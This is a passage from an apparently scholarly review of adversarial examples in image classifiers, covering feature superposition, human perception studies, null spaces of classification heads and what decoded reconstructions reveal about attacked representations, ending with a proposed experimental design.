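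This evidence suggests that an untargeted attack works largely by reducing the contrast of the features that identify the original object. This effect, which the paper calls masking, would weaken the representation's evidence for a panda without necessarily adding evidence for a gibbon. But the people in the test recognised the original object, whose outline was already in the photograph, so their success shows where the attack acts but provides little evidence of what the network encodes afterwards. VGG-16 also could not recognise the perturbation from any single network, so the average reflects what many networks have in common.

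Targeted attacks sometimes added features of the target class. In the averaged perturbations, a hen gained the larger, redder crest of a cock, and a Siamese cat gained orange fur and stripes. These features appeared when the two classes were closely related. For distant classes, such as a car and a snake, Menn and colleagues report that different networks make the change in different ways, so the features tend to cancel out when the perturbations are averaged.

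Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, found recognisable shapes of a distant target without averaging over networks. As they built up a single perturbation that pushed many photographs towards one label in a standard VGG-16, patterns resembling the target object, such as a nail, gradually appeared. Their method repeatedly strengthens the regions that activate the deep layers most, so the shapes are clearer than in an ordinary attack. The shapes still suggest that a standard network's representation of a class includes shapes people would recognise.

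### More features than dimensions

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with $d$ activations has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, the representation is $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. Reading out feature $j$ gives

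$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 400 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05, and the attack raises each by 0.05, together they add $400\cdot0.05\cdot0.05=1$ to the readout. That is as much as a fully active gibbon feature would add, although the gibbon feature has not changed.

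Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a linear network with encoding weights $W_e$ and classification head rows $w_s$ and $w_t$ for the original and target class:

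$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

In their toy networks, PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the final representation of vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between the rows of the classification head predicted how an attack changed the logits of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten. With two dimensions, though, the attack has hardly any choice of direction, and the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues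 claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

If interference is the cause, the attacked panda's representation could contain the panda's features plus hundreds of weak, unrelated ones whose sum the head classifies as "gibbon". It need not resemble the representation of a gibbon photograph. A nonlinear decoder might still recover the panda from the attacked representation. This would not work in a very narrow layer, because the attacked image and a real gibbon photograph could produce nearly the same vector.

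Gorton and Lewis provide some evidence on this from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They counted the active features in ResNet-18 for clean and attacked ImageNet images:

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
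| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

After PGD, the last stage has 2.8 times as many active features as it does for a clean image. If the representation had simply changed from one animal to another, the number should have stayed about the same. The counts don't show whether the panda's features are still among the 351 active features, and a sparse autoencoder may use too many features to describe activations unlike those it was trained on.

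Under FGSM, by contrast, the number in the last stage hardly changes. Rombach, Teterwak, Bordes and their colleagues used FGSM in their decoding experiments. PGD may therefore produce representations much further from a decoder's training data than any they tested.

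## What people perceive in the same images

The label "gibbon" counts as an error only because people still see a panda in the altered photograph. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually assume that people still see the original object, but several groups have tested this. Some asked participants to guess which label a machine had given, some asked which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and some asked what object a picture showed. A person can answer the first two questions the way an attacker intends and still see the original object.

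### Brief exposure

Elsayed and colleagues designed their experiment to make the attack as likely as possible to work on people. They optimised each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by up to 32 grey levels, enough for people to notice on the screen. The 38 participants saw an image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted their visual processing of the image. They then chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

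People made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean ones, but any noise might have that effect. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped version is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the predictions of two test networks in fewer than 1.5% of cases. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the flipped one.

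In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report that this difference was 4 to 9 percentage points across the three pairs of classes. Their first experiment has the same design as the 2018 one and the same number of participants for every pair, so it is probably the same data rather than a replication.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the attack pushes people towards a particular class, using trials in which neither choice was correct. A participant might see an airplane, altered towards "dog" by up to 40 grey levels, and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

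People who could look as long as they liked generally still assigned the images to their original class. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which their networks lack, may correct the error when there is time. They also allow that other perturbations, which attacks on such networks do not find, may fool people even with unlimited time.

A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that an attack partly hides the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped perturbation would often miss them. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed 50 people the cats and dogs without a time limit, the participants misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images, against 8.9% of those with a flipped perturbation.

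### A slight bias without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues' later experiments used smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 grey levels, and left the images on the screen until people answered. Participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph, so they could not choose between them by recognising the object. In the most convincing experiment, the attack had pushed one version of a photograph, such as an omelette, towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. If they had just preferred the cleaner or the more distorted picture, they would have picked the same version in both kinds of block.

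Averaged over all perturbation sizes, the 389 participants made the choice the attack intended on 55 to 57% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With a perturbation of 2 grey levels, they did so on 52% of trials. A network not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

A simple model makes these percentages easier to compare. Suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on a share $q$ of trials, and that people otherwise guess, with a probability $c$ of matching the attack by luck. The share of matching answers is then

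$$P=q+(1-q)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{P-c}{1-c}.$$

With $c=0.5$, an agreement of 52% gives a $q$ of 4%, and 85.3% gives 71%. The perturbation influences people in the same direction as it influences the network, but far less.

The perturbation also doesn't replace the object people see. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify single images, the participants made relatively few errors, even when pixels were changed by up to 16 grey levels. A person can find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another without seeing a cat in either.

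The bias suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call incomprehensible to humans. But as in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the attack had to fool several networks at once, and a perturbation made for a single network might affect people less.

The kind of network used to alter the images matters too. In another experiment, 396 people compared images altered using a convolutional network with images altered using a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of a picture directly. They chose the self-attention version as looking more like the target 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention network's perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with this difference.

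### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported a much closer match between people and networks. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments, in which each image stayed in view until the person answered. In most of them, participants guessed which label a machine had given the image. Many of the images were artificial patterns rather than altered photographs. AlexNet had confidently labelled these patterns as objects, such as a round golden blob that it called a bagel.

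Between 81% and 98% of participants matched the machine more often than chance in each experiment. That sounds like broad agreement, but it counts people who barely beat chance the same as people who agree every time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, illustrate the problem with an experiment in which people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images. A person who guesses blindly will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. Blind guessing would therefore produce an agreement rate of

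$$0.264+\tfrac12\cdot0.372\approx45\% .$$

Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person and the machine agreed:

| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
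| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a visible patch of noise | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered textures on 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People matched AlexNet's labels as well when Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" as when asked to guess the machine's answer, so the result doesn't depend on imagining how a machine would classify the image. But they still had to choose from a list, and none of the 335 people in these two experiments agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images.

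Only the last three rows concern objects that an attack had altered. For the digits, the model above gives a $q$ of 5 to 6%, although Zhou and Firestone had told people to ignore their first impression of the digit. For the 3D objects, $q$ is 19%. For the photographs with a patch, it is 47%, but the attack had changed only a visible area, which sometimes looked like a miniature of the target object. Zhou and Firestone did not test faint perturbations spread over a whole photograph, and they doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda photograph.

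The choice of alternative labels also explains much of people's agreement with AlexNet. AlexNet labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". Given three random alternatives, people might choose "volcano" because nothing else on the list is orange. Dujmović and colleagues therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which share the same visible feature. Over ten such images, with 100 people in each condition, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with similar ones (chance was 25%). AlexNet had chosen its label from 1,000 classes, including all of these alternatives, with more than 99% confidence.

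People also did no better than chance at matching the networks' labels to new noise-like images that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18. Their performance did not improve with patterns on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. With similar-looking alternatives, they chose the networks' label less often than expected by chance.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people recognised most of the images. They distinguish looking like something from looking to *be* that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to return a label in both cases, so some of its strange answers may reflect a forced choice, as with the apple that CLIP labelled "iPod".

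### Perturbations that change the reported object

Perturbations computed on robust networks affect people much more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD to alter photographs of animals, computing the changes on one standard and three robust versions of ResNet-50. Participants from a pool of 119 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

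The perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, that is a change per pixel value of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.077,$$

or about 20 grey levels. For comparison, two different ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 does not disturb people's recognition.

At this size, untargeted perturbations from the best robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Targeted perturbations led them to choose the attacker's category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This corresponds to a $q$ of 55%. Exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on an extremely short glimpse.

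Perturbations of the same length from the standard ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers, and neither did blending the photograph with a picture of the target category within the same limit. Size alone therefore can't explain the result. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 grey levels and still had to show the images very briefly to influence people, probably because standard networks can be fooled by patterns that people are much less sensitive to. A robust network resists many of these patterns, so an attack on it has to add parts of the target object to the image.

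It is debatable whether these images are still adversarial examples, as it was with the attacks on capsule networks that turned house numbers into the target digit. Elsayed and colleagues decide whether an image's true class has changed by asking what people see in it without a time limit. By that standard, their own images fooled people, while some of Gaziv and colleagues' images may now show another animal.

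People and robust networks still don't agree completely. A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a robust network trained from a different random start. Between these two sizes, the network makes an error that most people don't, and it remains an open question whether its representation still describes the original animal. Above the larger size, a reconstruction showing the new animal may only repeat what people see in the input.

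In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate whether images looked modified. The images came from six attacks that change colours or use diffusion models, without limiting how much each pixel value can change. People noticed the changes from all six attacks. The ratings don't show whether anyone saw the wrong object, because they cover only whether an image looked altered.

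### The visual cortex and AlexNet

People's answers alone don't show how the brain represents an adversarial image. In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) measured this using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned three people, including one of the researchers. Each person viewed 40 ordinary photographs, 40 slightly altered copies and 40 noise images. They saw each image for two seconds and judged whether it showed an animal.

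People recognise the altered copies but see nothing recognisable in the noise images. AlexNet mislabels the altered copies and gives each noise image the label of the matching photograph with more than 99% confidence. If representations match the final answer, the altered copies should resemble the photographs more closely than the noise images do in the brain, and the reverse should be true in the late layers of AlexNet.

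Zhang and colleagues did not compare each image directly with its partner. For every brain area and every layer of AlexNet, they made a table $D$ of how different the responses to each pair of the 40 photographs were. They made the same table for the altered copies and for the noise images, and then correlated the tables:

$$R_{\text{altered}}=\operatorname{corr}(D_{\text{photo}},D_{\text{altered}}),\qquad R_{\text{noise}}=\operatorname{corr}(D_{\text{photo}},D_{\text{noise}}).$$

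In all three people, $R_{\text{altered}}$ was higher than $R_{\text{noise}}$ in the four early visual areas examined and in the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects. In AlexNet, $R_{\text{altered}}$ fell with depth and $R_{\text{noise}}$ rose, but $R_{\text{noise}}$ was significantly higher only in the output layer. The intermediate layers therefore grouped the altered copies more like the photographs, the reverse of what one would expect from the labels. At layer 7, just before the output, the two did not differ significantly.

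This looks like evidence for a decision error in AlexNet, and another test supports that reading. Zhang and colleagues trained 120 models to predict brain activity from AlexNet's activations, using only the ordinary photographs. Of these, 113 also predicted the brain's response to the altered copies better than chance, but 111 did no better than chance on the noise images. AlexNet's activations for an altered photograph evidently still contain much of what drives the brain's response to it.

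Neither test measures how far an attack moves a representation. If an attack shifted all 40 representations by the same amount in the same direction, the Euclidean distances between them would not change, and $R_{\text{altered}}$ would be 1 however large the shift. The comparison with noise images is also a weak test, since an altered photograph's representation could change a lot and still be closer to the original photograph's than a noise image's is. The fall in $R_{\text{altered}}$ is consistent with the growing damage that Sabour and colleagues measured in CaffeNet.

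Zhang and colleagues also used a mild attack. They added random noise in small steps, kept each step that raised the probability of the wrong label, and stopped once that probability passed 50%, so the resulting images may be only just across the decision boundary. However, they report broadly the same results in AlexNet for a stronger attack that raised the probability above 99%.

The result for the brain is less surprising than the contrast suggests, because an altered copy has nearly the same pixels as its photograph and early visual areas mostly reflect an image's physical properties. These areas would respond similarly to both images even if people saw different objects in them. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures would make a better test, because people report a different animal even though the picture has changed much less than if another photograph had replaced it. Brain areas that reflect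 what people perceive should respond to the changed picture as they do to the new animal.

### Images that look different only to people

With an adversarial example, the network reacts to a difference that people ignore. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested the reverse case, using images that a network represents like a natural one. People often could not recognise these images. *MAME* explains metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Two images can be metamers for a network but not for a person, who may see a dog in one and a meaningless texture in the other.

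Engstrom and colleagues found similar pairs for a standard ResNet-50, examples of what Jacobsen and colleagues call excessive invariance. Because such pairs exist, people cannot always judge a reconstruction's accuracy by looking at it. If they see only a texture in an image reconstructed from the representation of a dog photograph, the reconstruction may still be accurate, because the network does not distinguish that texture from the dog.

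### Asking people to name the reconstructions

Whether a reconstruction shows a dog or a lion is a human judgement. In the decoding experiments, readers usually make it from a few published pictures, which they see alongside the original photograph and the network's label. Teterwak and colleagues' preference test came closest to a controlled comparison, but it used ordinary photographs and did not require viewers to name an object.

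The experiments on fooling images show that such a naming test could easily go wrong. If viewers can answer only "dog" or "lion", some will choose "lion" for a brown blur even when it contains no lion. Dujmović and colleagues' volcano example suggests that adding random alternatives would not solve the problem, because viewers can rule out whatever has the wrong colour or shape. The list would need to include other brown animals and "none of these", or viewers could name what they see in their own words.

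Viewers should also not know which pictures come from attacked images, and the set should include reconstructions of the unaltered photographs. If people call 30% of the reconstructions of unaltered dog photographs "lion", the same percentage after an attack is evidence of a poor decoder, not of an effect of the attack.

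## How far a decoded image shows what the network perceives

The network may not perceive a panda even if every viewer agrees that the reconstruction shows one. The network's label may not depend on the information the decoder used, or much of the panda may have come from the decoder rather than the network's representation.

### Directions that the classification head ignores

The head of ResNet-50 turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits, so many different representations produce the same logits. Adding a vector $q$ to the representation $h$ leaves every logit unchanged if

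$$Wq=0 .$$

The vectors that $W$ maps to zero form its null space. For a layer with $K$ inputs and $M$ outputs, where $M < K$, the null space has dimension $K-M$, which is 1,048 here (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020, *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*). The dimension is larger if some rows of $W$ are linear combinations of others.

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add one more direction. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so raising all of them equally changes no probability. The direction $p=W^{+}\mathbf 1$ does this, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones:

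$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h+\alpha p)\big)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh).$$

At least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions therefore have no effect on the classifier's probabilities, but a decoder can still use them. For example, adding a constant to every logit changed the contrast of Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions.

Many other directions have only a slight effect. Zöngür and colleagues rank the directions by factorising the head's weights as $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the space of representations, and the matching number in $\Sigma$ measures how strongly it affects the logits. They call the first $k$ directions decisive and the rest insignificant, and choose $k$ so that the decisive and insignificant parts of the representation have about the same average length.

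The classification head on a newer encoder doesn't always have an exact null space. ViT-base, a common vision transformer, has an embedding dimension of 768 (*Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, 2024), so a head with 1,000 classes could respond to every direction in the embedding. A linear probe for ten classes on the same encoder would still have a null space of at least 758 dimensions.

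### A changed label with much of the content in place

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, split a representation into the part that affects the logits and the part in the null space. If we leave out the bias, the split is

$$h=h_u+h_n,\qquad h_u=W^{+}Wh,\qquad Wh_n=0 .$$

Suppose that for a panda photograph the used part $h_u$ and the ignored part $h_n$ both have length 1. An attack replaces $h_u$ with the used part of a gibbon photograph, at right angles to the old one, and leaves $h_n$ alone. The logits are now exactly those of the gibbon photograph, while the cosine similarity between the old and the new representation is

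$$\frac{0+1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=0.5 .$$

If the attack had replaced the ignored part, $h_n$, instead, the similarity would also be 0.5, but no logit would have changed. When the attack replaces only the other part, a decoder that relies mainly on $h_n$ could still draw a panda. The cosine distances of 0.41 to 0.51 that Ganeshan and colleagues measured for PGD on Inception-V3 could come from many mixtures of these two changes.

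An attack on the label gives no direct reason to change the ignored part. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the representation is

$$\nabla_h L=W^{\top}(\hat p-y),$$

where $\hat p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. This vector has no component in the null space. But the attack can only change pixels. If $J$ describes how the representation responds to small pixel changes, a small step of size $\eta$ along the pixel gradient moves the representation by about

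$$\Delta h\approx \eta\,JJ^{\top}W^{\top}(\hat p-y).$$

Multiplying by $JJ^{\top}$ generally gives the vector a component in the null space, so the ignored part changes as a side effect, by an amount that depends on the network. Bai and colleagues found that attacks changed both the logits and the rest of an invertible network's code. The decoding experiments on ordinary classifiers do not report separate changes for the used and ignored parts, but anyone with the weights and the attacked images could compute them.

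A direction can also affect the logits without deciding the label. The choice between panda and gibbon depends on a single direction, $w_i-w_j$. The other used directions affect the remaining logits, which can carry information unrelated to the answer. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes could often predict the number or colour of background objects from the largest final logits of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The top two logits contained little information about the background, but a modest number of top logits was enough for the prediction.

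Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, combined a hidden image, which determined the network's label, with components from the network's null space. These components made up most of the picture and made it look like something else, but they did not affect the network's output. Someone who looks at a reconstruction from the full representation may be misled in the same way, by recognising content that does not affect the network's answer.

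### The same dispute about probes

Researchers who study language models have long debated whether a network uses the information they can read out of it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gives the example of a model that judges how two sentences are logically related. Researchers freeze the model and train a probe to predict the tense of the main verb from the model's sentence representations. They usually take the probe's success as evidence that the representations encode tense, but the model's judgements may not rely on tense. One reason, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

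A common response is to keep the probe simple, but even a linear probe can read features the network does not use. It can read any direction in the null space of the classifier's head, and the head uses none of these directions. This contradicts part of a view described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), which holds that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex one may pick up features it does not use.

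*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it that the system itself can exploit. The paper treats successful probing as a test of whether the information is present and whether the system can exploit it. This is reasonable for a small probe in the middle of a network, since the next layers could perform a similar computation, but less convincing for a diffusion decoder with many layers of its own. At a classifier's last layer, only the head remains, so the classifier cannot exploit anything in the head's null space, even if a decoder can.

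However, other programs may use what this head ignores. Zöngür and colleagues tried to detect images that belong to none of the training classes. The insignificant part of the representation worked better than the whole for images very different from the training data. Wang and colleagues report a similar result for a score, proposed by Cook and colleagues, that measures the share of a representation's length outside the null space. The score separated texture images from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 95.5%, which means it has a 95.5% chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one texture and one photograph, compared with 50% for guessing.

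Detecting a texture doesn't require identifying the animal in a photograph, and Wang and colleagues describe the null-space information as independent of class. *CORE* (2026) finds some class information in a leftover part of the features, though this part isn't necessarily the head's null space. The paper measures the cosine similarity between each image's leftover part and the average for its predicted class. The similarity was higher for images from the known classes than for images from outside them, by 0.267 and 0.325 in two transformers but by only 0.048 to 0.086 in convolutional networks. If an attack leaves such a part intact, a new head might recover the panda from it, and might do so more easily in a transformer than in a convolutional network.

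Whether the network perceives the panda then depends on whether "the network" means the encoder or the complete classifier. A classifier with a fixed head cannot respond correctly to the panda, but a search engine or language model attached to the same encoder might.

*Readout Representation* builds this dependence into its definition. A representation $h$ represents a signal $s$ if a chosen readout procedure $\pi$ returns it:

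$$\pi(h)=s .$$

Activations $h$ misrepresent the input under a readout $\pi$ if $\pi(h)$ differs from the true signal, as when a person sees a rope and reports a snake. For an adversarial image of a panda, the classification head could output "gibbon" while a decoder produces a picture of a panda. The same activations would then misrepresent the animal under the first readout and represent it correctly under the second. These results don't contradict each other, because the definition is relative to a readout, but it puts almost no limit on what counts as one. Even the exact inverse of an untrained invertible network would qualify.

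The ignored directions of a trained network raise a similar worry. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that these directions behave much as they did at random initialisation, because the loss does not depend on them. This can be only partly true, because training changes the earlier layers, which produce all 2,048 numbers. To the extent that it is true, a panda decoded from these directions is weak evidence of what the network has learned to recognise.

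### What the decoder adds

Bordes and colleagues describe RCDM as able to "project back" representations "to the manifold of realistic-looking images". This makes its pictures readable, but an attacked representation may be far from that of any photograph. If so, the projection produces one of several possible realistic images, all with representations far from the attacked one.

Suppose a decoder treats a representation as a noisy copy of a familiar one, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and pandas and gibbons were equally common in its training data. If the nearest panda representation is at distance $d_p$ and the nearest gibbon representation at distance $d_g$, the odds of drawing a gibbon are roughly

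$$\frac{P(\text{gibbon})}{P(\text{panda})}=\exp\!\left(\frac{d_p^2-d_g^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, $d_p=10$ and $d_g=9.8$, the odds are about 7 to 1, so seven of eight samples would show a gibbon, even though the representation is almost as close to pandas and resembles neither. If we swapped the two distances, seven of eight would show a panda. Real decoders don't follow this formula, but it shows why many samples can agree even when the representation is a poor match for what they show.

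Another experiment by Bordes and colleagues shows that RCDM doesn't simply return the nearest familiar object. They took the SimCLR representation of a dog wearing clothes, found the coordinates most often active in similar pictures, and set them to zero. RCDM then drew various clothes without a dog. When they instead replaced these coordinates' values with those from a picture of another dog, without clothes, RCDM drew that dog in clothes. So the decoder can respond to an edited part of a representation and keep the rest of the image's content. But Bordes and colleagues say this works better with self-supervised encoders. The lion came from the supervised encoder, for which the evidence against decoder bias is weaker.

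A decoded picture may also look realistic because the generator is better rather than because the representation is richer. Teterwak and colleagues note that Dosovitskiy and Brox's earlier decoder recovered colours, textures and a rough arrangement from logits, but that nobody would mistake its pictures for photographs. Their own generator produces far more natural images. Some of the improvement comes from extracting more information, and some from what the generator has learned about photographs in general.

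### Recovering images from noisy representations

*Readout Representation* avoids trained generators for this reason. It uses a deep image prior, in which an untrained convolutional network produces the picture and the search adjusts that network until the picture's representation matches the target. The network's structure favours smooth, natural-looking pictures even without training on photographs.

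They measured tolerance to random noise by the representation size, which is the largest correlation distance from which the search still recovered the photograph. As a control, they added noise to the photographs themselves and fitted the deep image prior directly to the noisy images, without an encoder.

| Where the noise was added | Representation size |
|---|---|
| Pixels (control) | 0.32 |
| VGG19, conv1_1 | 0.81 |
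| VGG19, conv2_1 | 0.78 |
| VGG19, conv3_1 | 0.73 |
| VGG19, conv4_1 | 0.40 |
| VGG19, conv5_1 | 0.11 |

If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the activations have variance $v$, the resulting correlation distance $c$ is approximately

$$c\approx 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/v}} .$$

The noise could have nearly 13 times the variance of the activations at conv3_1, but only about a quarter of their variance at conv5_1. The prior accounts for some of this tolerance, as the control shows, but not for the much higher tolerance in the early layers.

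A familiar picture decoded from an early layer is weak evidence that a disturbance was harmless, because the picture would still appear after enormous random disturbances. This redundancy has mostly disappeared in the last block of VGG19. Correctly classified photographs also had larger representation sizes than misclassified ones, especially in later layers, though the comparison used only eight of each. These sizes apply to random disturbances, not to attacks.

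With the untrained prior, reconstructions from the larger CLIP model were unstable and often came out as a single flat colour, at every layer shown. We could therefore learn nothing about an attack from a blank reconstruction of an attacked CLIP representation. For such encoders, researchers seem to have to choose between a prior that often fails and a trained decoder that may add content.

Other tools for looking inside networks can also be unreliable under attack. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which small input changes altered explanations of networks, including both maps of important pixels and descriptions in terms of learned concepts.

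### Layer, strength and objective

Mikriukov and colleagues also measured how the size of the change in activations depends on the attack. They attacked five convolutional classifiers with 50 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes, covering every pair of original and target class. With PGD and a closely related attack, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations fell faster and faster with depth, to nearly 0.2 in the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet. The minimal Carlini-Wagner attack changed the activations less. A decoder applied to a late layer after PGD would therefore receive very different input from a decoder applied to an earlier layer or after a minimal attack.

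They then tested which part of the change matters. Let $f_L$ be the network up to layer $L$. The attack changes the activations by

$$\tilde\delta=f_L(x+\delta)-f_L(x).$$

A factorisation of the positive part of these changes gave three main components $m_i$, each of length 1. Mikriukov and colleagues added growing amounts of one component to the clean activations,

$$f_L(x)+\gamma\,(\tilde\delta\cdot m_i)\,m_i ,$$

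and let the rest of the network finish the classification. In each case they show, one or more single components raised the probability of the target class and lowered that of the original, though more slowly than the full change did. Another component usually supported the original class. So some of what an attack does inside a network is unnecessary for the wrong label, and some of it even works against that label.

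Components for the same target class were often similar across different attacks and original classes, including vehicles, animals and fruit. This suggests that the networks have directions associated with each target class and that many attacks use them. It is evidence that the attacks change the representation rather than crossing the final decision boundary purely by accident, but the experiment doesn't show whether a decoder would produce an image of the target from such a component.

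### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

Each published decoding experiment lacks some of the controls needed to tell whether a decoded image reflects a changed representation, information the network doesn't use, or the decoder's bias. A decisive experiment would apply all of these controls to the same images.

An experiment to test this would need many photographs, chosen before anyone looks at the reconstructions. If half of the attacked images decode to the original object, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 22 percentage points with 20 images and 3 points with 1,000. The target classes should look very different from the original objects, such as "airplane" for a photograph of a dog. The main attack should be projected gradient descent (PGD) with many steps and several random restarts, using perturbations small enough that people still see the original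 object. A minimal attack, which alters each image just enough to change its label, would show how much of the change in the reconstructions comes from pushing the same images further past the decision boundary than necessary.

Testing a standard and a robust ResNet-50 would connect the results to earlier work, and testing SigLIP2 and DINOv3 would extend them to newer encoders. The researchers would decode each encoder's final representation and several earlier layers separately. They should use at least three methods with different biases: search with an untrained prior, a decoder trained on pixel error, and a diffusion decoder.

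Training a second copy of each decoder on both ordinary photographs and attacked images would help. The copy trained only on ordinary photographs shows what ordinary images the representation resembles. The second copy would learn to reconstruct the original object wherever the attack leaves enough information. If the original photograph shows a dog and only the second copy reconstructs it, the information about the dog has survived in an unusual form. The test attacks should differ from the training attacks, because the decoder could otherwise learn to undo one particular method.

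Feature adversaries could be used to check the decoders, as they were for search. If a photograph of a car is altered so that its final representation matches a dog photograph's, the decoder should produce the dog. A decoder that produces the car instead is using something other than that representation, and its reconstructions of other attacked images are not trustworthy.

The opposite control is a random change of the same size in the representation. By the noise formula above, matching a correlation distance of 0.5 requires noise with three times the variance of the activations. An attack may concentrate its change in the used part, so the random change should match the attack's length in $h_u$ and in $h_n$ separately. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) does something similar in a simple regression model, drawing 200 random perturbations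 from the directions the model responds to and 200 from those it ignores. If random changes turn dogs into airplanes as often as the attack does, the decoder is responsible. Because such random changes usually give representations that no image produces, the experiment should also include ordinary pixel noise as large as the attack.

Researchers would run every reconstruction back through the encoder it came from and record its label and its distance from both the clean and the attacked representation. They would need that same encoder to test whether a picture reproduces the representation under study. Allakhverdov and colleagues used CLIP or SigLIP2 to compare originals and reconstructions for all their decoders, which measures only how similar the pictures are. People would then name what each reconstruction shows without knowing which ones came from attacked images.

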